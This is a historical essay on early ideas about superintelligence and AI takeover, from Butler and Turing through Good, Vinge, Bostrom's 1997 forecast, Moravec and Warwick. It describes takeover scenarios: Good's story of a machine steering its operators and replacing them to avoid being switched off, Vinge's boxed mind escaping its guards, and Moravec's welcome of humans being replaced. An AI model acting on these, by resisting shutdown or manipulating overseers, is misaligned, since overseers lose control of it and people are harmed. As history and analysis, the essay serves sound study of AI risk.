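# Early framings of superintelligence as an existential risk and the takeover problem

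## What machine takeover meant before the mid-1990s

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future without human consent. Worry about a takeover usually rests on the prediction that people will one day build a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, whatever it runs on (cited in Burden and colleagues, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). In the late 1990s a small group of writers argued that such machines could arrive within decades. Many of them met on internet mailing lists for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They disagreed about whether the machines would rescue humanity, replace it or destroy it. Most of the ideas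 they debated were already in print, the oldest since 1863.

A few terms recur throughout. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-feeding rise in intelligence that the statistician I. J. Good expected once machines could design better machines. The singularity, as the novelist Vernor Vinge used the word, is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and, he argued, people can no longer predict what comes next. Displacement means humans lose their leading role to machines, possibly slowly and with some people's approval. Extinction means no humans are left.

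Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. If AI systems ran every army, bank and power station on Earth, and no person could overrule them or switch them off, that would be a takeover even if nobody died and everyone was kept fed and comfortable. A machine that malfunctioned and released a virus that killed everyone would cause extinction without taking control of anything.

### Butler and Turing

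The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution, Butler published a dialogue for and against the theory in a Christchurch newspaper in late 1862. In June 1863 the same newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

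Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argued that usefulness to people acted on machines as natural selection acted on animals, so designs improved from one generation to the next, much faster than any animal had. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which would serve machines as intellect had served humanity. Over the ages, he predicted, humans would find themselves "the inferior race".

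Butler wrote that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his present "wild state". He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need them to feed them, repair them and build their young. He recognized that this protection might end if machines ever learned to reproduce, and that people had an interest in making this possible. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and argued that if people could no longer do this, it only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

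The letter is satire, and its argument has a gap. Selection for usefulness should produce useful machines, and Butler never explained how machines bred to serve would become masters. But the takeover he described doesn't require a rebellion, because people come to depend on machines a little more each day until they can no longer stop. Butler later put the piece into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the "Book of the Machines", as John Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

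Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, cited Butler's novel in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible and consider the consequences. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as Butler had imagined. Butler had allowed ages for this, while Turing expected it to happen quickly once it began. But he did not predict that it would begin soon. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, he said only that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

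In that broadcast Turing also said that even if humans could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Historians still disagree about how far he was joking. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the talk of machines taking control as comic-strip stuff. Turing certainly enjoyed teasing intellectuals about their jobs, but whether or not he was joking, he laid out the steps from machines that learn to machines that take control.

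### Good and the docile machine

Turing did not clearly explain why the machines would pull ahead so quickly. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to an explanation in 1949 lectures, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI. Von Neumann said that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level, each could build something more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive".

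Irving John Good, who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, turned this into an argument about intelligence. He first set it out in a paragraph near the end of a lecture on early neural networks, which IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good argued that once people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take on all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

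Good also thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Later writers call this transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and still disagree about how long it would take.

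In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the route in more detail. The hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching a baby's intelligence would only take money, though many times as much, and a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. Good wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which he cheerfully called a possible route to world government. He does not seem to have minded that the machines would make this decision. His guess for the date was 1978.

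The most quoted version is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

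The explosion followed "unquestionably", Good wrote, and this is the step to doubt. For the process to run away, each improved machine must find the next improvement without much more trouble than the last one took. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get cleverer, the process slows down. Good knew about the worry. In 1962 he had allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, in which case the hope for explosive progress would lie with specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of that volume added a note saying that some problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

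Good was more confident in answering the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He also answered the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, saying that it could improve itself bit by bit instead.

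The condition about docility is odd because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. It must therefore already be cooperative before anyone knows how to make it so. Good offered no method for this in 1965. He was keen to see the machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued it, half seriously, at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant.

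### Why not switch it off?

Good gave more thought to what could go wrong in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) than he had five years earlier. He proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped they would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also took up the suggestion, which Turing had not rejected, that humans could keep control of the power switch.

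Good's answer, which Muehlhauser reproduces at length, is a story about office politics. The machine recommends who should operate it, choosing older men who have no fear of losing their jobs, and recommends that they get good pay. Then it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if need be, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must, if possible, watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they do with politicians.

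In Good's 1970 story, the machine starts with no weapons or physical power. It gives advice that people find sensible, and each time they accept it, the next piece of advice becomes harder to refuse. The off switch works throughout, but people become less willing to use it. The story shows how a machine with a motive to avoid being switched off could get past its operators, but Good assumed the motive without explaining it. The general argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, which philosophers now call instrumental convergence, came decades later.

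Good later became more pessimistic about intelligent machines. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, which nobody read aloud. In it, Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He believed that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he wrote of himself in the third person, "He thinks we are lemmings".

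### Vinge and the locked house

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, gave the late-1990s writers their vocabulary. *Technological Singularity* (1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from a computer that "wakes up", a network, a close link between people and computers, or biology. He expected progress to speed up once it arrived, because minds that can run through possibilities faster can invent faster. Humans had outpaced natural selection by testing ideas in their heads instead of waiting for generations to live and die, and the new minds would outpace humans by a similar margin. He called the event a singularity because old models of the future would stop working. It would begin a "Posthuman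 era".

Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This criticism applies to Good's 1965 paper, but rather less to his 1970 one.

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could keep such a machine locked up and simply use its answers. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine themselves confined at home, with only limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge said there was little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's time. He called an ordinary mind running fast "weak superhumanity", and thought a mind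 of a better kind would differ from ours far more. As an analogy, he suggested that a dog's mind would gain little human insight from a thousand years of doggy living.

The thought experiment shows well how little a guard can follow. It also assumes, as Good's story did, that the prisoner wants to leave, and that the guards act on what comes out of the house. They could ignore that output, but then there would have been no reason to build the machine.

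Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He believed that any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. His essay relies mainly on competition, which is also why he thought governments could not stop the singularity even if all of them were terrified of it. He argued that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first, because the military and economic advantage was so great. He gave no evidence for either claim about incentives. If a safe design turned out to be nearly as able as an unrestricted one, the argument against built-in rules would lose most of its force.

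Vinge considered the physical extinction of humanity possible but suspected it was not the scariest outcome, pointing to the different ways humans treat animals. Even in his best case, ordinary people would have no real authority. He hoped that humans would become their own successors, and that those who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

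Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine disagreed about how far computers were from the power of a brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do so much computation that computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

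### What "take over" meant

Later readers sometimes apply the word "takeover" to early texts that do not use it. Muehlhauser uses "machine takeover" to describe both Turing's 1951 talk and Good's 1959 lecture. Turing's phrase was "take control". In the 1959 passage, Good wrote about utopia and extermination but did not mention machines seizing or gaining control, though this is easy to infer. Butler wrote of "supremacy" and of the "beneficent rule of the machines".

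By the 1970s, writers were using "take over" in a fairly narrow sense. In a passage of the 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagined that "the machines took over and men became redundant and ultimately extinct", with extinction as the last step. He reasoned that if machines cannot be conscious, a world with only machines in it has a utility of zero. He judged this preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, whose utility he put below zero. In a 1974 article from the same timeline, Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the ultraintelligent machine "may take over and render the human race redundant", but did not mention anyone dying.

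The modern definition also requires that machines take control against human wishes, but the early writers did not insist on this. Butler's humans are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. A writer named Cade, also in Muehlhauser's timeline, argued in 1966 that nations would surrender their big decisions to "mechanical ministers" because any nation that refused would be dominated by those that accepted. He expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, wondered whether people could keep some sort of control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". These texts did not separate takeover from displacement, as we would now. When they describe machines taking over, they mean only that machines would be in charge afterwards, and the reader has to learn from the surrounding text whether people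 agreed to it or survived it.

### The Extropians list

Much of the later argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. The extropians were transhumanists with a strong faith in technology and growth, and their list hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The wiki article *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves and others, credits Vinge with increasing the discussion there, though it misdates his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

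The archive is incomplete, and accounts of it conflict. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that subscribers had agreed to keep the posts from before 1998 private, and that nobody could publish them without asking everyone involved. A reader who made a public mirror of the archive then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in it and asked why. The reply beneath the article was "I probably got the year wrong." The year was wrong, since anyone can read earlier posts such as Yudkowsky's *Sites*, of 18 November 1996. The reader described the mirror as covering 1996 to 2003, so posts from the list's first five years are still missing, and claims about who first raised an idea there in that period are hard to check.

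Yudkowsky's 1996 post advertised two of his web pages, one of which offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

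## Nick Bostrom's 1997 case for superintelligence by 2033

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997), a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, outlined a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, so by about 2033. He estimated how much computing the human brain does and when computers would match it. Then he asked where the software would come from, how quickly machines would pass the human level, and whether anyone would stop them. An early version is dated 10 December 1997. Bostrom revised the paper in October 1998 and added four postscripts, the last in March 2008.

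Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence must excel in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could run on computers or on brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it might or might not be conscious. In the 1998 revision, he added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Without this exclusion, a critic could argue that people already live among superintelligences without great harm.

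### Counting the brain's operations

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, or a hundred billion. Each has about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second. Bostrom assumed that a signal contains about 5 bits, and multiplied:

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He gave the answer as 10¹⁷ operations a second, though the product is in bits a second and he counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

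His lower estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions a second. Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

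Bostrom described this method as working out the capacity of one neuron and multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain, but Moravec scaled by size. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's total, so scaling by neuron count would give only 10¹² operations per second, less than the fastest computer of 1997 could do. Size may be the better guide, since neurons differ in how many connections they have, but the lower estimate depends heavily on using size rather than neuron count.

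That fastest computer did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. To project forward, Bostrom used Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles at a regular interval. The usual figure was 18 months, though recent data suggested 12. The dates then follow from the number of doublings needed after December 1997:

| Target (operations a second) | Multiple of the 1997 machine | Doublings | If power doubles every 12 months | If power doubles every 18 months |
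|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 67 | 6.1 | early 2004 | early 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 67,000 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 167,000 | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 |

Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one. The upper dates fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, so he seems to have calculated with that figure and rounded it only in the text. Because computing power grows exponentially, errors in the brain estimate have a limited effect on the dates. Bostrom pointed out that if the exact timing of a neuron's signals raised the requirement tenfold, this would add only three to five years.

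These dates were for the best supercomputers. Bostrom thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines as powerful. Adding ten years to 2024 gives 2034, close to his 2033 deadline, though he never gave this calculation himself.

The hardware forecast held up well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing the lower estimate within his forecast window. By June 2018 the fastest machine, Summit, reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ according to TOP500 (2018), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Two years later, TOP500 (2020) ranked Fugaku first at 4.2 × 10¹⁷, above even the unrounded upper estimate. Between December 1997 and June 2020, top supercomputer speed doubled about every 15 months, midway between Bostrom's two assumptions.

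Growth at the top has since slowed. China's LineShine led the November 2026 ranking with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). This is about nine times the upper estimate, but speed has doubled only about every 32 months since Fugaku. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond 2012. The comparison with the brain is rough, because the ranking measures a particular kind of arithmetic and nobody knows how much of it corresponds to one signal in the brain.

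Moravec was further off about who would use the machines. He asked why anyone would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that AI data centers now buy so much new hardware that the supercomputer ranking has recorded its fewest new systems in 33 years. Bostrom, by contrast, had allowed that AI researchers might get their machines sooner if funders came to appreciate what superintelligence could do.

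Bostrom also used the estimates to explain AI's poor record in the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that computers of the time had about the power of an insect's brain and achieved about an insect's intelligence. He quoted Moravec's account that AI researchers had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so their computing power barely rose even as computing got cheaper. Bostrom concluded that the cause of the past failure would soon be gone. This follows only if hardware was the sole cause, but he described another problem in the same paper, which was that nobody fully understood how the brain learns.

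### Software from the brain

One way to give a machine knowledge is to type it in, as a team had been doing for over a decade with CYC, a huge collection of facts and rules. Bostrom doubted that CYC would persuade any skeptic, and he preferred a network that learned as a child does. Such a network would need good learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of experience, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply. The starting structure was harder to provide, because engineers would have to copy inborn circuits one by one if each mental ability depended on its own intricate circuit.

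Bostrom argued from the brain's plasticity that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does not depend on much detailed built-in knowledge. When a young child's cortex is damaged, other areas can often take over the lost functions. Experimenters had rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. In people who went blind early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille by touch. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. Bostrom thought the human brain had outgrown those of its ape-like ancestors too quickly for evolution to have built much detailed knowledge into the new parts. Moravec similarly noted that the genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons.

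If the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learner, engineers need to understand only its basic principles. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

Bostrom himself raised the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people do but no abstract language. He replied that the difference might be something simple, such as a missing drive to learn about abstract relationships or, more likely, a change in a few basic parameters of the cortex. But if such a small difference matters that much, engineers could get nearly everything right and still build a system that lacks abstract language. The evidence from plasticity is also limited, because it shows that the cortex learns a great deal but not how it does so.

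Bostrom backed the wrong method for how machines would learn. He doubted backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, then adjusts all the connections to make the error smaller. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly, because training time rose dramatically with size. It also needed a precise correction for every output, and he could not see where these corrections would come from outside narrow, specialized tasks.

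He had more hope for Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. In the December 1997 version, Bostrom (1997) called this rule "perfectly scaleable" because each adjustment involves only two neurons, however large the network is. That keeps the computation for each adjustment small, but it does not show that a larger network will learn anything more useful. By October 1998, he wrote only that the rule might scale better than backpropagation, and that it would probably need to be combined with learning by reward and perhaps with rules yet to be discovered.

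The large language models of 2026 learn by backpropagation, in networks with many billions of connections. The corrections turned out to be easy to find, because the network guesses the next word in ordinary text, where the right answer is already present. Training large networks does take an enormous amount of computing, as Bostrom feared, but he also predicted that an enormous amount would become available. He does not seem to have considered that better hardware might overcome his objection to the algorithm.

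So engineers did not have to wait for neuroscientists to find the brain's own learning rules. Bostrom was closer to right in preferring learning over hand-coded knowledge. A fairly general network with a simple learning rule and a lot of data can acquire abilities that nobody programmed into it, which is roughly what he thought the ferret experiments showed.

### From human level to superintelligence

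Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. His main reason was I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. He added that each improvement would be worth more at that stage, so funding would rise.

The 1998 revision gives another argument, which requires no progress in software. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, a human-level AI moved to new hardware after 18 months would think twice as fast. After a few more doublings it would become a "weak superintelligence", similar to the sped-up ordinary mind that Vinge had described. The argument depends on Moore's law holding after human-level AI arrives, and Bostrom had little confidence in the law beyond 2012. At the rate the top supercomputers have improved since 2020, a tenfold speedup would take almost nine years.

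He also pointed out that machines could copy skills from one another. A person has to go through medical school to become a surgeon, no matter how many surgeons there already are. If one AI mastered surgery, others could load its program or connection strengths and immediately be just as good. Moravec observed that this was already happening with speech recognition, where training took months or years but each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. In December 1997 Bostrom also suggested combining the best of several machines into one, but in the revision he said this would depend on how their designers had built them.

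Companies now routinely do the simpler kind of copying, training a model once and running many copies of it. Copying spreads abilities that some machine already has, so it cannot by itself make machines better than the best human in a field. But superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, also requires breadth. A machine that could load the best available skill in every field would be skilled in more fields than any person.

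### How likely by 2033?

In the 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, without meaning to deny that there was also a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He had sounded more confident in another paper of the time, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), which gave superintelligence a better than even chance within 40 years, "possibly much sooner". The two estimates are compatible because the second extends to 2037, but the 1997 abstract should not be read as a firm prediction.

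In the earlier postscripts, Bostrom checked his forecast against events. In 2000 he thought hardware was somewhat ahead of schedule, partly because IBM was planning a machine for about 2005 that would do over 10¹⁵ operations a second. In October 2005 the fastest computer ran at about a quarter of that speed. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI that year, and no major one by 2008.

In 2005 Bostrom also discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a small column of cortex in much more detail than he had assumed necessary. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about nine times what LineShine can do. Bostrom said that if the project succeeded, it would give a firm upper bound on the computing power needed for human intelligence, but he did not claim that AI would have to wait for it.

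As of December 2026, Bostrom's deadline is about seven years away. The best AI systems outperform experts in some fields, but none is yet much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Specialists disagree about whether one will arrive by 2033. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could come within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of an interview from June 2026. Wiblin reports that the philosopher Toby Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. Bostrom's 2008 figure still looks reasonable if Ord is right, but Irving's forecast would make it too cautious.

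### Building it without a guarantee

Bostrom was confident that people would choose to build superintelligence once they could. Every step towards it would bring large profits. Customers would want better drugs, better entertainment and relief from boring or dangerous work, and armed forces had their own reasons to want AI. He also saw no natural stopping point. He expected these incentives to overpower any resistance easily until AI reached human level. Beyond that, he thought strong political opposition was conceivable, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to humanity's supremacy or even its survival.

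Bostrom first brings up danger here, as a possible source of delay. He asks whether fear of a takeover would stop anyone from building the machines, not yet how to prevent a takeover.

The two versions describe that fear differently. In December 1997 Bostrom wrote that development would continue if policy-makers could be sure there would be no "artilect revolution". "Artilect", short for artificial intellect, was the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's word, and Bostrom also mentioned de Garis's prediction of a war over whether to build such machines. By October 1998 Bostrom had removed both references. He now asked whether programmers could arrange a superintelligence's motives to guarantee "perpetual obedience and subservience, or at least non-harmfulness", and called this a contentious question. He had come to treat the danger as a problem of machines' motives, and he continued to do so in his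 later work.

The guarantee also changed, from perpetual obedience in the conclusion of the December version to never harming human beings in the revision. A machine that took over the world against people's wishes but kept them all safe and comfortable would violate the first guarantee, but could arguably satisfy the second.

Both versions conclude that people will build the machines if someone finds a way to guarantee safety, and will probably build them even if nobody does. The argument for the second claim is thin. In the main text of the revision, Bostrom wrote only that development "might well continue" without a guarantee, and nothing he wrote between that passage and the conclusion justifies "probably". He thought profit, curiosity, ideology and the desire for new capabilities might be too strong for a ban to succeed. Like Vernor Vinge, who had argued in 1993 that competition would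 defeat a ban, he did not test this view against any real attempt to stop a technology. He also allowed that strong opposition might appear at around human level, so development may have a natural stopping point there.

So far events have gone his way. Some people now call for a global ban on advanced AI, but none is in force. Bostrom has also produced an argument of his own for going ahead without a guarantee. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people alive today, who he assumed have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone. People still gain life expectancy on average if

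(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any x below about 97%.

The calculation leaves out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledged, and compares only launching now with never launching. When he allowed for safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best policy was often to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He had predicted in 1997 that people would probably accept the danger, and in 2026 he argued that doing so would often be in their own interest.

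In both versions of his 1997 paper, Bostrom also suggested that the lack of a guarantee might not stop the work because some people might not regard the gradual displacement of humans by machines as a bad outcome. He did not say whether he agreed. In a footnote to *Predictions from Philosophy?* he left open whether the replacement of humanity by "something arguably superior" should count as a doomsday. Moravec, who had supplied Bostrom's lower estimate, looked forward to such a replacement.

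## Moravec, de Garis, Warwick, Kurzweil and Joy on machines replacing humans

Others besides Moravec looked forward to a world run by machines. In February 1996 the philosopher John Leslie complained in *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996) that several people working on artificial intelligence thought it might be good if computers replaced everyone, because computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter than humans. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. The best-known writers on the subject around that time agreed that machines would or could surpass people, but disagreed about whether this was bad and whether anyone should stop it.

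In his own book, *The End of the World*, which came out the next month, Leslie treated human extinction as a subject for philosophy. Computers were a small part of the book. The engineer Ronald Bracewell's review, Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), lists 23 dangers from it, including "disasters connected with computers", ozone loss and the production of a new big bang in a laboratory. Leslie feared that computers might replace humans, but he also pointed out that they already helped control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically.

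Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 40% in the article and about 30% in the book. He had raised it from 5% because of the cosmologist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. If humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all the people who ever live are alive today, but if it lasts for many more centuries, the share might be one in 10,000. Being alive now is then a thousand times more likely if the end is near, and applied in full, the argument would raise a 5% risk to 98%. Leslie evidently gave it much less weight than that. Bracewell objected that after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie only reported what he felt "inclined to say". The estimate also covers every danger on the list, so it doesn't show how likely computers are to end humanity.

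### Moravec's comfortable retirement

Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, was the most cheerful advocate of replacement. In *Mind Children* (1988), which *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children* excerpts, he predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it. He argued that people already keep much of their knowledge outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, human culture can continue without human bodies, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

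In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with the brainpower of a reptile, then a mammal, then a primate and finally, in the 2030s, a human. Robots would take over farming and manufacturing, and almost all people would make a living by entertaining each other. But robots don't buy entertainment, so money would accumulate in the robot industries while their customers ran out of it. Moravec thought voters would fix this by taxing the robot companies and paying everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

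Moravec thought people would remain in charge for a while. Only humans could vote, and they would write the law into the software that ran each company, much like the laws built into Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Some of these laws would make obedient companies act together against any that went rogue. The writer Charles Platt, who interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, objected in *Superhumanism* that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people created it.

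In Moravec's scenario, the arrangement breaks down in space. High taxes on dangerous facilities drive companies to move their research off the Earth. When a parent company goes bankrupt, its research division carries on without customers or voters to answer to, and begins to redesign itself. Humans who want to turn themselves into robots also have to leave, giving up their legal rights in exchange for a severance payment. Moravec called both groups "Exes". They compete for matter and energy, and those that fall behind get eaten. He thought humans who stayed too long on Earth might routinely be eaten too. He told Platt that he didn't expect humanity to last long under these conditions, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless".

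This is both a takeover and an extinction, but Moravec did not regard it as a loss. He told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

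Moravec also argued that humanity had little choice. In a passage of *Mind Children* quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he admitted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but said that something else, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun, would destroy us sooner or later anyway. He reasoned that a larger and more capable culture can deal with larger dangers, which are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

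The mathematics is sound. Suppose the risk of destruction is 1% per century and never changes. The chance of lasting n centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 500 centuries and keeps shrinking towards zero. Now suppose that growth halves the risk every century. The chance of surviving forever is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × … ≈ 0.98

But in Moravec's argument, the culture survives even if the people do not. Someone who fears an asteroid because it would kill everyone gains nothing if robots kill everyone first. The dangers he listed are also mostly rare or very distant, so they give little reason to hurry. People could spend a century learning to control the machines and still have them long before the sun expands.

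### Slavery or merger

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery" under machines, with human farms and perhaps human pets. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent inhabitants, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans. He thought a network with no means of acting on the physical world could only take over banking and trade. But he expected armed forces to connect intelligent networks to missiles and pilotless aircraft, and each side would need its system to be smarter and quicker to fire than the enemy's. Nobody could then switch off their own machines without leaving themselves defenceless.

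Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998) has a chapter on the year 2050 in which machines keep castrated humans in camps and work them for almost 16 hours a day, because people are good at climbing into awkward places. Most go to the incinerator before they turn 30. When Yudkowsky praised Warwick's "sense of enthusiasm" on a mailing list in October 1999, Fehlinger (1999) replied by copying out the chapter in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*.

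Warwick's military argument is the stronger one, because it explains why people would give machines power and why they could not easily take it back. His comparison with animals is weaker, since humans want things from animals and he does not explain what machines would want. It is also unclear why machines far cleverer than people could not build a robot that climbs. Unlike Moravec, Warwick wanted to prevent the outcome. His main book on the subject, *March of the Machines* (1997), proposed an urgent anti-proliferation treaty, according to the publisher's description. He later had surgeons implant devices in his own nervous system, and in *I, Cyborg* he explored whether people could avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading themselves.

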